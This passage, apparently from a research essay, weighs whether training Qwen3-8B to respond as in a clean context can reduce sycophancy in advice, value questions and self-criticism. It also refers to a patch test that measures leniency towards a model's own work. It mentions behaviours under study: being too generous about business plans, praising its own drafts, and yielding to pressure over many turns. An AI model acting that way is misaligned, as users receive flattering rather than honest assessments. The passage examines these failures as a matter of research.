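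### Advice, values and self-criticism

Training a model to respond as it would in a clean context doesn't require a known correct answer, so a developer could use it for business advice as well as maths. The improvement on Python and database tasks suggests that Qwen3-8B learned a general tendency to discount its own premature replies. But maths problems have three features that advice often lacks.

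These conversations come with a clean prompt because the researchers made each one by cutting up a complete problem. For a conversation about advice, someone has to write the clean prompt and decide, for example, whether to include the owner's eleven years in the trade. If they leave out a relevant fact, training will teach the model to ignore it.

The clean-context answer is also usually right in school maths. If the model is too generous about business plans even in a fresh session, the same training would teach it to be just as generous at turn eighty.

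Finally, the model doesn't need anything from its earlier replies to solve the maths problems, but in self-criticism those replies contain the work it has to judge. To assess the letter to the landlord, it would have to read its own draft closely and discount its own praise of it. Lin and colleagues' trained model could still find a number in an earlier reply, but that is much easier than judging a draft. Running Khullar and colleagues' patch test before and after this training would be more informative, because it directly measures whether a model is too lenient towards its own work.

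On a question of value, such as how to care for an elderly parent, someone may spend ten turns making a good argument that might change a sensible adviser's mind. A clean prompt would have to keep the argument and remove only the pressure that came with it. Training on maths gives a model no practice at distinguishing the two.

The results on less checkable tasks don't settle the matter. Qwen3-8B scored only 1.8 points lower on summarising when given the task piece by piece than when given a clean prompt, so there was little loss for training to recover. The ratings of poems and arguments are better evidence about advice, but the only contamination in those tests was a single sentence of opinion.
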